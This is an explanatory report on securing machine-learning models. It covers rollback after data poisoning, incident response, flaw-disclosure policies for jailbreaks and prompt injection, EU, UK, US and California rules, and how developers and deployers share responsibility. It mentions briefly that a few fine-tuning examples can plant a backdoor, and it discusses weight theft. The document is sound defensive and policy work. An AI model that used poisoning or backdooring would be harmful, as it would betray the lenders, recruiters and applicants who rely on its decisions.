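Rollback means returning to an earlier version that the owner believes to be sound. The owner needs the old weights and the matching code and settings, and should practise the change before an emergency. Suppose the lender retrains weekly, someone poisons its data in week 10 and the lender notices in week 16. The versions from weeks 10 to 16 are suspect, so the lender has to go back to week 9. The model then lacks everything it had learned since, including any new kinds of fraud, until the lender retrains it on clean data. A lender that keeps only the last four versions would have none it could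 trust. The recruiter cannot roll back a model that its supplier has withdrawn, so it would have to switch to another supplier or have people read the CVs.

### Incident response and retirement

An ordinary incident plan lists whom to call, which machines to isolate and which passwords to change. A plan for a model also has to define what counts as an incident because, as Musser and colleagues point out, attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. The lender could, for example, treat three linked applications with false details as an incident, even if no one can prove that the applicants were targeting the model.

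The staff then have to preserve the inputs, the outputs and the exact version of the model, because overnight retraining may destroy the evidence. Next, they have to choose between taking the model offline and leaving it running with extra protection. Musser and colleagues expect owners to leave a model running more often than they would ordinary software, since a full repair may be impossible. The choice is easier if the owner has worked out the consequences of each option in advance. The recruiter can have people read CVs for a week at little expense, but taking the developer's model offline may stop the products of thousands of customers.

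If someone has stolen the developer's weights, neither choice gets them back. The developer can close the route the thief used, change every key stored near the weights, and warn the authorities and its customers. It should also assume that attackers now have white-box access to the model it is still selling.

The owner also needs a plan for retiring a model, because a model that nobody uses can still do harm. Its weights may reveal training data, and attacks developed on it may also work on its successor. The owner should delete the copies it no longer needs, including backups and test copies, and cancel the access keys for them. It may have to keep one copy offline, with the records, in case a rejected applicant challenges an old decision.

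### Reporting flaws

Outsiders often find weaknesses that the owner has missed, and they need somewhere to report them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 of the companies (36%) had no channel for reports, and that only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws in AI at all. The policies that named particular flaws treated them very differently:

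| Flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues found that nine of the ten policies that addressed model extraction accepted reports of it. The other companies did not say whether they wanted such reports, so a researcher who tests their models anyway takes a legal risk. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised some protection from legal action, compared with 18% of those that did not.

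Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties tend to cite the lack of a fix. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that stopping them all may be infeasible, while OpenAI says in its own that such problems "cannot be fixed directly". These are fair reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, since a patient person can produce them in large numbers. They are weaker reasons for not wanting reports of them, because a report can still help the owner decide what to monitor or which tool to take away from the model. The travel company Priceline makes a sensible compromise by reviewing reports about AI case by case and paying for flaws that someone could exploit in a meaningful way.

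One flaw often affects several companies. If the lender finds a backdoor in its base model, the developer, the site that hosts the file and everyone else who downloaded it need to know. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. There was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so the person who found it had to fill in several forms.

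Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose and whether it involves images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal even to send as evidence. These answers determine which questions come next. The reporter can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. The form's software then produces a machine-readable report and sends it to the developers, databases and government agencies the reporter selects. It keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unrepaired flaws.

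The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several recipients have promised to connect their systems. It has not yet measured whether people report more flaws this way or whether companies respond sooner. It has also put off dealing with flaws that pass from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. The lender's report would therefore reach the main recipients, but probably not the other companies that had built on the same file.

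### What the rules require

Some rules on the security of models bind companies, and others only advise them:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025 |
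| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55 |
| UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the ETSI standard based on it | Developers and users of AI systems | Voluntary |
| NIST's AI cybersecurity profile and control overlays | Any organisation | Advisory for private companies |
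| California's SB 53 | The largest developers of frontier models | Binding since January 2026 |

The EU counts systems that score job applicants or borrowers as high-risk, so the lender and the recruiter both come under Article 15 if they operate there. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality as the attacks to plan for. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". The article sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. A strict limit would be hard to justify while attackers can still fool even hardened models, but the loose wording does not make clear to the lender when it has done enough.

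Article 15 treats resilience to errors and faults separately from resistance to attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the same division in research, where natural robustness often concerns ordinary changes in the data. A recession, for example, could change who applies for loans. The lender needs both kinds of test, since a model that performs well in a recession may still be easy for an attacker to fool.

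The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A high-risk system put on the market before the new date falls under the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could therefore have a reason to postpone a redesign that would make its model safer. The strength of that reason depends on what counts as a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on a related question, when a modification is substantial.

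The developer already has binding duties under the EU AI Act if its model is among the most capable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, it must test the model with simulated attacks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The act's preamble is more specific, but it only guides interpretation and creates no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page says that the testing should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market, and that outside testers may do it. *Recital 115* mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

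A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the code of practice. The code's chapter on safety and security covers physical security and insider threats as well as hacking, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. A developer that does not sign the code still has these duties and has to prove by other means that its protection is adequate.

The UK government published its code in January 2025. Its 13 principles range from staff training to disposing of old data and models, and include keeping track of assets. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification a few months later. NIST's profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The overlays adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular cases, such as an organisation that fine-tunes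 a model. The lender may find this advice more useful than Article 15 because it is closer to a list of tasks.

California's law addresses weights most directly. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow it. The state does not prescribe a level of security, so a developer that plans only modest security can comply by describing it accurately. But the law makes it risky for a company to claim more protection than it has.

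### Developer or deployer?

A model's developer and its deployer, the company that puts it to use, can each argue that the other should be responsible for securing it. A recruiter that rents a model cannot retrain it, inspect its training data or see its weights. The developer can do all three, and one improvement protects every customer at once. Many customers are also small firms that struggle with ordinary security. But only the deployer decides what the model controls. The developer does not know that the recruiter's model reads CVs from strangers, and cannot have a person check its scores before the recruiter acts on them.

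The EU assigns most duties to a system's provider, and that role can pass to another company. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A recruiter that buys a finished product for scoring CVs is a deployer, with lighter duties, but one that rents a general chatbot and instructs it to score CVs has probably become a provider and may not realise it.

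The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, and the 2026 amendments added fines for refusing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The recruiter could then be responsible for defending a model against attacks while its supplier refuses to give it any information about the model. The recruiter would do better to secure that information by contract before it builds anything, or to choose another supplier.

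Different rules decide when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a general-purpose model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, notes that the act itself does not settle the question, and describes a test under which the modifier becomes the provider if it used at least a third as much computing as the original training. The lender is far below this threshold. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so a base model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens needed about 7 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 20 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

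The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is easy to measure but a poor guide to security, since ten fine-tuning examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. A lender that fine-tunes carelessly can therefore make a sound model dangerous while the original developer remains the legal provider of the general-purpose model. The lender would still be responsible for the loan system as a whole under Article 15, which is better than relying on the computing test alone.

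The most workable way to divide responsibility for a model is by who controls each part. The developer should answer for the weights, for testing them and for telling customers what the tests found, because nobody else can. The deployer should answer for the data it adds, the tools it connects and the decisions it lets the model make. This leaves a gap when the deployer needs a repair that only the developer can make, such as retraining the model against a new attack. A contract can cover this by setting how soon the developer must respond and how long it must keep the old version available, though a small recruiter has little power to negotiate with a large developer.
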